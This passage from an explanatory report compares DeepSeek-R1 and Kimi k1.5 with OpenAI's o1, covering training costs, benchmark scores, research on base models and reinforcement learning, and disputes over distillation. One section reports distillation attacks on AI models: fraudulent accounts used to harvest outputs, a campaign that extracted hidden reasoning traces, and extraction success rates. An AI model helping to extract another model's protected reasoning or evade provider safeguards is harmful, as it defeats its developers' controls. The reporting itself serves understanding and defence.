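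The $294,000 is what it would cost to rent the chips for R1's successful training runs. It excludes DeepSeek's other development costs, the largest of which was pretraining DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek also mentions preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips, but leaves them out of the table. The table also omits the unsuccessful attempts with smaller models, step scoring and tree search, the wages of researchers and annotators, and the price of the chips themselves. For a laboratory that already had a base model as good as V3 and knew what to do, the figure is a reasonable guide to the cost of the final step, and few such laboratories would have found it hard to pay. Moonshot disclosed neither the cost nor the size of its model.

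### How the models compared with o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI had released to developers on 17 December 2024, which was stronger in mathematics than the one announced in September. Kimi's scores come from Moonshot:

| Test | o1 (December) | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 79.8% | 77.5% |
| MATH-500 | 96.4% | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| Codeforces rating | 2,061 | 2,029 | – |
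| Codeforces percentile | 96.6 | 96.3 | 94 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 91.8% | 90.8% | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.7% | 71.5% | – |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 47.0% | 30.1% | – |
| Aider-Polyglot | 61.7% | 53.3% | – |

R1 and o1 scored almost the same in mathematics and contest programming. R1's lead on AIME was less than a tenth of a question on a fifteen-question paper. o1 was clearly better at science questions, code editing and, above all, factual recall. DeepSeek had trouble reaching o1 from mainland China, so it used OpenAI's published scores instead of testing the model itself. Differences of a point or two may therefore come from how each company tested its model.

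Moonshot also claimed to match o1, but it used o1's September scores of 74.4% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH-500. Kimi beat both scores but was slightly behind the December version on each test. Its Codeforces result is also hard to compare with the others because it relied on majority voting. In Moonshot's own tests on recent LiveCodeBench problems, Kimi scored 62.5% and o1 scored 67.2%. Kimi scored 74.9% on MathVista, a test of problems that combine mathematics and pictures, which R1 could not attempt.

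All of these tests carry the risk that a model has seen the questions before. DeepSeek took its mathematics training questions only from competitions held before 2023 and removed any text that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with a test question. In mathematics alone, this eliminated about six million pretraining documents. The filter can't catch a paraphrase, however, so DeepSeek also tried R1 on newer competitions:

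| | Average human contestant | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 12, November 2024 (out of 150) | 61.7 | 84.0 | 98.3 | 141.0 | 143.7 |
| AIME, February 2025 (out of 15) | 6.2 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

The 2025 AIME is the better test because it took place after R1's release. R1 scored 75% on it, about five points lower than on the 2024 exam, while o1 stayed at about 80%. Such a small drop is little evidence that R1 had memorized the earlier exam. R1's combined result would have qualified a student for the US mathematical olympiad.

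DeepSeek also collected 366 problems from 93 competitions held in 2024, including olympiads. R1 solved 61.8% of them, while GPT-4o solved 24.7%. R1 used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem, ranging from under 7,000 on the easier problems to over 18,000 on the hardest. It was strongest in algebra and number theory and weakest in geometry and combinatorics.

DeepSeek ran these tests itself. Visitors to Chatbot Arena also found R1 competitive, and on 24 January R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model after the site adjusted for the style of the answers. But R1 scored 20 points below o1 on Epoch AI's mathematics tests. That gap is much larger than any in DeepSeek's mathematics results and is the main reason to doubt that R1 had fully caught up with o1, even in its best subject.

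## Did rivals learn from o1's own outputs?

DeepSeek and Moonshot had each described a way to train a reasoning model without copying o1. But within days of R1's release, OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek obtained o1's hidden reasoning, and R1 probably didn't need it. DeepSeek may well have trained on ordinary answers from OpenAI's models, but the evidence for this is mostly statements by OpenAI, Microsoft and the US government.

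### What o1 let a rival copy

Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body founded by OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, calls the copied model the "teacher" and the model trained on its outputs the "student". It distinguishes authorized from adversarial distillation. From October 2024, OpenAI sold authorized distillation that let customers train the small GPT-4o mini on o1-preview's outputs, but its terms barred them from using those outputs to build a competing model.

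A reasoning model can produce three kinds of text worth copying. In the potato problem, the final answer is 322, perhaps with a short explanation. A summary of the reasoning might mention that the model worked out the weight for the morning and the afternoon, then added them. The raw trace would contain every step, including, say, a wrong figure of 109 kilos that the model noticed and corrected. o1 and its first rivals differed in which of these they showed:

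| Source | Final answers | Summaries | Raw traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 in ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | No |
| o1 through the API | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI's research post | Yes | No | A few examples |
| DeepSeek's preview (20 November 2024) | Yes | No | Yes |
| QwQ (28 November) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (19 December) | Yes | No | Yes |

o1's final answers were easy to collect, and they held more than a bare number. OpenAI said it had taught o1 to repeat useful ideas from its hidden reasoning in the answer, so a reply to a mathematics problem usually contained a tidy solution. A tidy solution leaves out the wrong turns, though, which Qin and colleagues had found valuable in training.

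The summaries were less useful. OpenAI reported in its December system card that it was still using the summarizer built for o1-preview. Collecting summaries in bulk would have taken many accounts because ChatGPT had weekly message limits.

O1's raw reasoning traces would have been the most valuable outputs to rivals, and OpenAI protected them from the start, partly for competitive reasons. Within days of the September launch, users who had asked o1-preview about its reasoning reported that OpenAI had emailed them warnings to stop.

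### The case against DeepSeek

The earliest allegation concerns events in 2024, before R1 came out. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's API. This is the most relevant claim against DeepSeek because the timing fits R1's development. But o1's API returned final answers without the reasoning behind them. The data could also have come from GPT-4o, which was far cheaper and would have been useful for training an ordinary chatbot.

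The accusations became public at the end of January 2025. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation, but it published none. The company said in a separate statement that it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek might have improperly distilled its models.

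FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington national security institute, puts the claim more strongly. It states that OpenAI and Microsoft both said DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on ChatGPT, and argues that this contradicts R1's low reported cost. But the allegation and the reported cost could both be true, because DeepSeek's figure covers the rental of chips for its own training runs, which would have cost about the same wherever the data came from.

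On 28 January, Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, congratulated DeepSeek in a post on X and wrote that its R1 paper showed it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. This could be true even if DeepSeek had also used OpenAI's outputs somewhere in its training data.

Most later claims are about later models. Some developers suspected that DeepSeek had trained its updated R1, released in mid-2025, on Google's Gemini. Such training would not explain how the original R1 caught up with o1 in January.

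On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the US House Select Committee on China. OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had tried to get around its access limits, according to Taipei Times (2026). It also accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. The warning was about DeepSeek's training of the next generation of R1, according to a Bloomberg account relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims DeepSeek Distilled US Models To Gain an Edge*.

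John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the committee, went further, saying Chinese companies would go on exploiting American models "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". The memo's account of continued access more than a year after R1's release is weak evidence that DeepSeek was built this way, because a company may start distilling a rival's models after it has built its own. The memo still makes the 2024 allegation somewhat more believable, since it describes the same company doing the same kind of thing.

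### DeepSeek's reply

DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. Its researchers told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports. They conceded that R1's base model, trained on the web, must have taken in whatever AI-generated text was there.

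The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* has a longer version of this concession. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. But it noticed that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and accepted that V3-Base might have learned from those models indirectly. It denied deliberately adding OpenAI's outputs during the "cooldown", the last phase of pretraining, when developers often feed a model their best data.

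The dates limit how much this could have helped with reasoning. DeepSeek says V3-Base's knowledge cutoff is July 2024, two months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1-preview. The OpenAI answers on those pages would therefore have come from GPT-4, GPT-4o and older chatbots. Those answers could have taught V3-Base to set out a solution step by step, but so could the large amount of mathematics and code that DeepSeek says the data contained.

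DeepSeek names only its own models, chiefly R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, as the sources of R1's reasoning examples. Programming contest sites keep their test cases private, so DeepSeek had the older DeepSeek-V2.5 write small programs to generate tests. It then ran known correct and incorrect submissions to find out which tests worked.

The denial has gaps. Many of the general examples in R1's second round of fine-tuning came from the data that DeepSeek had used to turn V3-Base into a chatbot, and DeepSeek has said little about where that older data came from. If DeepSeek had collected answers from ChatGPT in 2024, that data would have been an obvious place to include them. They would have improved R1's conversational style and general knowledge more than its mathematics. DeepSeek hasn't published the training data, so nobody outside the company can check.

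Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face and one of the paper's referees, could not be completely sure that R1's training data contained no OpenAI examples. But he thought other labs' attempts to replicate the work showed that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without such examples. Huan Sun of Ohio State University, who was not a referee, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

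Tunstall's argument is about whether DeepSeek needed o1's outputs, which is easier to test than whether it used them. R1-Zero supports the argument because it reached o1's level on AIME without worked examples. Outsiders who doubt DeepSeek's account of its data can still try the same kind of training on V3-Base, which DeepSeek published.

Moonshot says it prompted a model to write the long solutions used to fine-tune Kimi k1.5, but doesn't name the model. Google and Alibaba disclosed no more about their training data. OpenAI's accusations in early 2025 were about DeepSeek, which had disclosed more than the other three companies.

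### What a follower could learn from visible traces

Three research groups tested how far distillation alone could take a model. The first was the Shanghai team that had built trees of solutions, which in November 2024 asked o1 directly for long solutions instead. In *O1 Replication Journey – Part 2*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an Alibaba mathematics model on tens of thousands of these. In the team's own tests, the fine-tuned model solved 13 of 30 AIME problems, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini.

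The team published this partly as a warning. It wrote that groups claiming to replicate o1 were often distilling it without saying so, and that a model trained on another model's outputs is unlikely to surpass that model. It also worried that young researchers would learn to collect outputs instead of working out how the original model was built.

The other two groups used models that showed their reasoning. NovaSky, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, released Sky-T1-32B-Preview in January 2025. It had QwQ solve problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, and kept the traces that ended in a correct answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then rewrote those traces in a consistent format. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) collected traces from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on 59,000 questions, then selected 1,000 that were hard, varied and well formatted. Both groups then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct,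 an ordinary Alibaba chatbot, on the traces they had selected.

| | O1 Replication Journey, Part 2 | Sky-T1 | s1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | o1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
| Training examples | Tens of thousands | 17,000 | 1,000 |
| Training time on H100 chips | Not given | 152 chip-hours, about $450 | 7 chip-hours, about $20 at the same rate |
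| AIME 2024, before and after | – → 43.3% | 16.7% → 43.3% | 26.7% → 56.7% |
| MATH-500, before and after | – → 87.2% | 76.2% → 82.4% | 84.0% → 93.0% |
| GPQA Diamond, before and after | – → not given | 45.5% → 56.8% | 49.0% → 59.6% |

The costs include only the final training, not the base model, the failed attempts or the teacher model's outputs, although Google was offering Flash Thinking for free at the time. The scores are also rough. Sky-T1 and s1 started from the same base model, but one team found that this model solved 5 of the 30 AIME problems and the other found that it solved 8.

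Even allowing for that, the gains in mathematics are large. Both student models beat or roughly matched o1-preview on AIME, and their training was cheap enough that a graduate student could have paid for it. On GPQA, which tests science, they scored well below o1-preview's 73%.

The s1 team also tested how much the choice of examples mattered. Training on all 59,000 questions took 394 chip-hours and raised the AIME score only from 50.0% to 53.3%. A random 1,000 gave 36.7%. (The 56.7% in the table required an extra step. When the model tried to stop thinking, the researchers added the word "Wait" to its text, which made it continue and sometimes catch a mistake.)

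Only a little over half of the 1,000 traces ended in a correct answer, so the student probably learned to write at length, try alternatives and check its work, rather than new mathematics. It probably already had most of the knowledge it needed from pretraining.

A better teacher model still improved the student's results. When the s1 team replaced Gemini's traces with R1's on the same 1,000 questions, the student's GPQA score rose by four points. The student also answered 9 of 15 questions correctly, up from 4, on the first paper of the 2025 AIME, which was too new to have been in its training data.

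These results show why OpenAI would want to hide o1's traces, since a thousand good ones could have saved a competitor a lot of work. But the results don't show that any competitor had o1's traces. QwQ and Gemini displayed their reasoning to everyone, so Sky-T1 and s1 didn't need leaked traces from o1.

The order of events also counts against the idea that DeepSeek relied on raw traces. DeepSeek's preview was the first rival model to show its long reasoning openly, so DeepSeek had no public traces to train it on. To build the preview the way NovaSky built Sky-T1, DeepSeek would have needed thousands of hidden traces from o1-preview or o1-mini within ten weeks of their release. By January it could have used QwQ's or Gemini's traces for R1, but R1-Zero was already better at math than QwQ.

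Part 2 is the more awkward result for DeepSeek's defenders. OpenAI's API did not return raw reasoning, so the Shanghai team presumably trained on the long solutions in o1's visible answers. Those were enough to reach o1-preview's level in mathematics. DeepSeek could have done the same for its November preview, and nothing in its announcement rules this out.

R1 is harder to explain this way. It scored 79.8% on AIME, nearly twice the Shanghai model's score and higher than the scores of both o1-preview and o1-mini. Developers could not use the stronger, finished o1 through the API until 17 December, less than five weeks before DeepSeek published R1 and its report. At most, o1's answers could have given DeepSeek a somewhat better starting point for reinforcement learning.

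### Distillation disputes in 2026

The accusations grew much larger in 2026 and shifted from o1 to newer models. On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges (roughly 1%) to DeepSeek and more than 13 million to MiniMax.

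None of this bears directly on o1, since Anthropic had no reasoning model until a month after R1 came out. But Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says that the laboratories wanted either good responses to train on or tens of thousands of new tasks for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had used about 80,000 questions for R1's reasoning training: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. A strong model that can write and grade such questions saves a lot of labour, even if its reasoning stays hidden.

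The US government took up the issue that spring. In a memorandum of 23 April, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale copying, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies developed models.

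The agencies dated the campaigns to at least late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. DeepSeek was finishing R1 and Moonshot was working on Kimi k1.5 around that time, which gives Microsoft's earlier observation some official support. Still, the date applies to the six companies as a group, and the models they were accused of using included Claude, Gemini and Grok as well as OpenAI's.

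#### The July campaign

OpenAI did not report until 2026 that outsiders had extracted hidden reasoning from its models on a large scale. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, dated the first activity to early July. On 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the public was right to care about distillation but that solving it was ultimately a technical matter, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). Over the next two days, OpenAI recorded 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users.

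*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the number of suspicious users reached 15,000 before OpenAI stopped the campaign on 28 July. Sixteen thousand prompts is close to the number of examples NovaSky used to train Sky-T1. If most of the prompts returned a full trace, two days would have been enough to collect a useful training set. OpenAI has not disclosed how many did.

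OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but was unsure whether all of it was connected. Johnson notes that the company gave no technical evidence for the link and declined to share more, citing security. OpenAI also said other developers' models had the same weakness.

#### How much do exact traces add?

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an experiment on the value of the reasoning traces that the company was protecting. OpenAI trained copies of the same student model on either a strong teacher's exact reasoning traces or the summaries and final answers that ordinary users can see. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), the students trained on exact traces generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. They kept their advantage after a small amount of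 reinforcement learning.

Two months earlier, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They pointed out that researchers usually test a defence straight after distillation, whereas a real competitor would then train its model with reinforcement learning. When they added this step, student models that had learned from data easily available through current APIs improved as much as those that had learned from the full hidden traces. They concluded that a defence probably fails if it reveals enough to reconstruct the reasoning approximately.

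The two results may be compatible. OpenAI applied only light reinforcement learning, and further training might have closed the gap. It also tested cybersecurity skills, where a summary could omit important details. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in showing that hidden traces are worth protecting.

The finding of Javaheri and colleagues is more relevant to the race to match o1, because DeepSeek and Moonshot both relied heavily on reinforcement learning. It suggests that o1's raw traces would have helped them less than Sky-T1 and s1 might suggest. It also means that hiding the traces would have done less to stop a competitor that had o1's answers and a good training method.

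OpenAI has nevertheless tightened its protection of hidden reasoning. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in the company's own tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The company has also closed thousands of linked accounts a week, and in some weeks tens of thousands.

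The 54.0% makes it hard to assume that o1 never leaked, since OpenAI had years to improve its defences between o1 and GPT-6 Astra. But it is not an estimate for o1, because it depends on attack methods that people may not have known in 2024.

O'Shei, a software developer, objects to the stronger protection for much the same reason Willison objected to o1's hidden traces. Customers pay for the reasoning tokens, and the first sign that an automated agent is going wrong often appears in its reasoning. If they can't read it, they may not notice the problem until the agent has done damage.

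## How much did a strong base model matter?

DeepSeek gave much of the credit for R1 to its base model, V3-Base. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, V3-Base's pretraining data contained so much mathematics and code that the model could already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then find the good ones and make them more likely. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a similar view in a January 2025 post, writing that several companies could now build a model like R1 "as long as they're starting from a strong pretrained model" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*).

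Together these statements suggest that reinforcement learning mostly brings out reasoning a model has already learned in pretraining, and that only laboratories with strong base models could therefore follow o1 quickly. In 2025 researchers tested the claim about reinforcement learning, mostly on small models. Their results largely support it for mathematics, but the kind of text used in pretraining often mattered as much as the model's size.

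### The base models of late 2024

DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024, less than four weeks before R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, so it costs far less to train and run than an ordinary model of its size. DeepSeek called V3-Base the strongest open-weight base model available, especially in code and mathematics, and gave this breakdown of its cost:

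| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the context to 128,000 tokens | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek did the pretraining in less than two months on 2,048 H800 chips. Its reported cost for the base model leaves out earlier research and trials of different designs, algorithms and data, so it understates what a newcomer would have to spend. Even so, that cost is about 19 times the $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero and R1, which means the base model accounts for most of R1's known cost.

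Alibaba released its Qwen2.5 models in September 2024, a week after o1-preview, in seven open-weight sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba pretrained them on 18 trillion tokens, up from 7 trillion for the previous generation. It added the data used to train its specialised mathematics and programming models, and had older Qwen models write more text on those subjects. It also cut back on online shopping, social media and entertainment pages, which it considered repetitive and too common on the web. Alibaba also used DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm to turn Qwen2.5 into a chatbot, so it had experience with the method before it released QwQ.

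DeepSeek matched o1 within a month of releasing V3, but it already had reasoning models before V3 came out. It had put its preview online in November, reportedly using a much smaller base model. It also trained the V3 chatbot partly on the outputs of an R1-series model, which Epoch AI describes as a version of R1 built on the older DeepSeek-V2.5. DeepSeek therefore did not need V3 to build a reasoning model, or even to pass o1-preview in mathematics, but it may have needed V3 to match o1 itself.

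This history also makes the V3 chatbot a poor guide to what pretraining alone achieved. The chatbot solved 39.2% of AIME problems, partly because it had learned from a reasoning model. R1-Zero solved only 15.6% at the start of its training.

### The same training on a smaller model

DeepSeek tested the importance of the base model fairly directly. It took the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and trained it much as it had trained R1-Zero, for more than 10,000 steps. It then fine-tuned another copy of the same model on the 800,000 examples it had assembled for R1's second round of fine-tuning, without any reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* has scores for both, which can be set beside those of QwQ and R1-Zero:

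| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0% | 90.6% | 54.5% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| V3-Base with reinforcement learning (R1-Zero) | 77.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 50.0% |

After similar training, V3-Base scored 31 points higher than the Qwen model on AIME and 21 points higher on GPQA. This is the best evidence that a stronger base model mattered, though some of the gap may exist because DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's token limit but not the Qwen model's.

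The distilled model is harder to explain with the simple account. It started from the same Qwen model and scored 26 points higher on AIME than the version trained with reinforcement learning. Either reinforcement learning had failed to bring out much of what the model could do, or the model had learned something new from R1's examples. Either way, a lab with a middling base model could achieve most of R1's performance by training on R1's examples.

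DeepSeek published six distilled models along with R1:

| Starting model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% | 954 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% | 49.1% | 1,189 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% | 49.0% | 1,205 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 59.1% | 1,481 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% | 62.1% | 1,691 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0% | 65.2% | 1,633 |

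The 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 beat o1-preview's 44.6% on AIME but was far behind it on GPQA. The models built on Meta's Llama did about as well as Qwen models of similar size, so the choice of model family made little difference when the teacher was good. But nobody outside DeepSeek had R1's traces before January 2025, so the companies trying to match o1 in the autumn of 2024 could not use this method.

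Success with reinforcement learning also depended on more than the base model's size. After its early failures with small models, DeepSeek advised others to use large ones, but it did succeed with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model specialised in mathematics. After about 10,000 updates, this model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME and 18.1% of the 2025 exam, while Alibaba's chat version solved 7.9% and 4.6%. DeepSeek chose it because Alibaba had released it in August 2024, before o1-preview, so its pretraining data could not have included answers from o1. Its improvement is further evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't depend on such answers.

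### Why Qwen improved and Llama did not

Small models from different families can respond very differently to the same training. To find out why, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must combine a few numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The puzzle requires trial and error but hardly any mathematical knowledge.

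Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B both began with low scores and went through the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. After about 30 steps, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60%, compared with 30% for Llama.

Gandhi and colleagues suspected that the difference lay in four habits: checking results, abandoning an approach that isn't working (backtracking), setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before training. Even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters seldom backtracked. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model does in its successful attempts, so if a model hardly ever backtracks, there is almost no backtracking to reinforce.

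To test this, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed the habits, fine-tuned Llama on them, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen, even when all of the example solutions were wrong. It stayed at about 30–35% when the examples had an empty chain of thought or meaningless filler as long as the real solutions, so longer answers alone didn't help.

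They got a similar result by changing Llama's pretraining. The habits were uncommon even in web pages about mathematics, so the researchers selected pages that contained them, had a Qwen model rewrite these as questions with reasoning and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. After reinforcement learning, this Llama also matched Qwen. A control version, trained on the same amount of rewritten mathematics without the habits, improved little.

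Qwen2.5's pretraining data was about two million times larger than this remedial set. If the result holds for bigger models and harder problems, a company whose base model lacked these habits could have added them very cheaply. Moonshot did something similar with the small set of long solutions it used to prepare Kimi k1.5. But Gandhi and colleagues tested only 3-billion-parameter models on one puzzle, and reasoning habits cannot replace missing knowledge.

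Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that knowledge mattered too. Reinforcement learning on competition mathematics barely improved the same small Llama model, but it helped much more when they first continued the model's pretraining on mathematical text. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to a range of open base models and found that their reasoning developed in different ways. Results from Qwen alone are therefore weak evidence about other models.

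### The dispute over the "aha moment"

DeepSeek's best-known evidence that reinforcement learning had produced something new was a passage written by an intermediate version of R1-Zero. Partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the beginning. DeepSeek presented this as a sign that the right incentives could lead a model to develop advanced strategies by itself.

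Earlier sceptics had found self-correction in smaller base models, but not in V3-Base, the one DeepSeek had used. Liu and colleagues tested V3-Base on 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's template. One answer included "Aha!" where it introduced a useful identity. Another, about Pascal's triangle, included "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", followed by a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. Nearly all the base models in the study showed some self-correction.

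R1-Zero corrected itself more often than V3-Base on the same questions, though Liu and colleagues found that its self-correction did not necessarily mean higher accuracy. Their findings fit DeepSeek's own counts of words such as "mistake" and "check", which rose during training. V3-Base already corrected itself occasionally, and reinforcement learning seems to have made it do so regularly, which is still an important change.

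Such words are also an imperfect measure of rethinking. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) mentions a replication of R1-Zero's training in which the model learned complex self-correction but never adopted the human tone of DeepSeek's example.

Liu and colleagues also questioned the growing length of the answers. GRPO divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens in it. Suppose the model gives two wrong answers to the potato sum, each with an advantage of −1. If one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, each token in the short answer gets a penalty of 0.01, and each token in the long one only 0.001. Training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, so the model's wrong answers can become longer.

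The team removed both this division and the division by the standard deviation, then trained a small Qwen model. Its wrong answers became much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. Its answers still grew longer at first as its reward increased, so the flaw in the formula explains only part of the growth.

Liu and colleagues also found that many attempts to reproduce R1-Zero had probably overstated the gains from reinforcement learning because they started from Qwen models. The smallest Qwen2.5 mathematics model averaged 7.9% on five tests with R1-Zero's template, but 33.1% when it received only the question. Reinforcement learning brought it to about 40% either way. A researcher who used the template would report a gain of about 32 points, most of which only undid the damage from an unsuitable prompt. Liu and colleagues suspected that Alibaba had pretrained these models on questions joined to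 their answers, which would have raised their scores before any reinforcement learning.

This criticism applies less to R1-Zero. Of the models in the study, V3-Base was the least likely to answer a question without a template, so it was close to a pure base model.

In practice, however, a strong base model was very useful. Liu and colleagues started from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and, after 27 hours of training on eight chips, reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, almost level with o1-preview. That was in March 2025, six months after OpenAI's announcement.

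### Can reinforcement learning add new abilities?

To find out whether a model has gained an ability or only become more reliable, researchers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a question with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Imagine a test with two questions. A base model solves each one 10% of the time. After reinforcement learning it solves the first 80% of the time but never solves the second. The average scores are:

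| Attempts per question | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% |
| 10 | 65% | 50% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as good on a single attempt, which is what most users care about. But given enough attempts, the base model can solve both questions, while the trained model can solve only one.

Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University found this pattern in real models in April 2025. Their paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when given one or a few attempts at a problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and often overtook them. But distilled models could solve problems that their base models could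 not. DeepSeek had seen a milder version of the pattern in its mathematics model a year earlier.

Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain all of the base models' success when they are given many attempts. They could explain some of it, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. But Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning behind most of the correct answers.

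DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8% of AIME problems with a single attempt and 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts. It gave no 64-attempt score for V3-Base, so it is unclear whether the base model could have solved the same problems with enough attempts.

In mid-2025, *Spurious Rewards*, a study led by University of Washington researchers, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even when its training rewards had nothing to do with whether its answers were correct. Random rewards raised the model's MATH-500 score by about 21 points, compared with about 29 points for rewards for correct answers. Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards, and some got worse.

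The researchers traced much of Qwen's improvement to its habit of writing short programs as part of its reasoning, even though it could not run them. Answers that included these programs were more often correct. The clipping in GRPO tends to favour whatever a model already does frequently, so even random rewards made the habit more common. Those rewards carried no information about which answers were right, so the gain came from a habit Qwen had already learned in pretraining.

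Some of these gains may have come from memorization. In July 2025, *Reasoning or Memorization?*, by Wu and colleagues, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the MATH-500 questions word for word after seeing the first 60% of the text. It could not do this with problems published after its release, so it had very likely seen the test questions in pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorized, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. The random-reward result is therefore better evidence of a problem with testing Qwen on MATH than of how reinforcement learning works in general.

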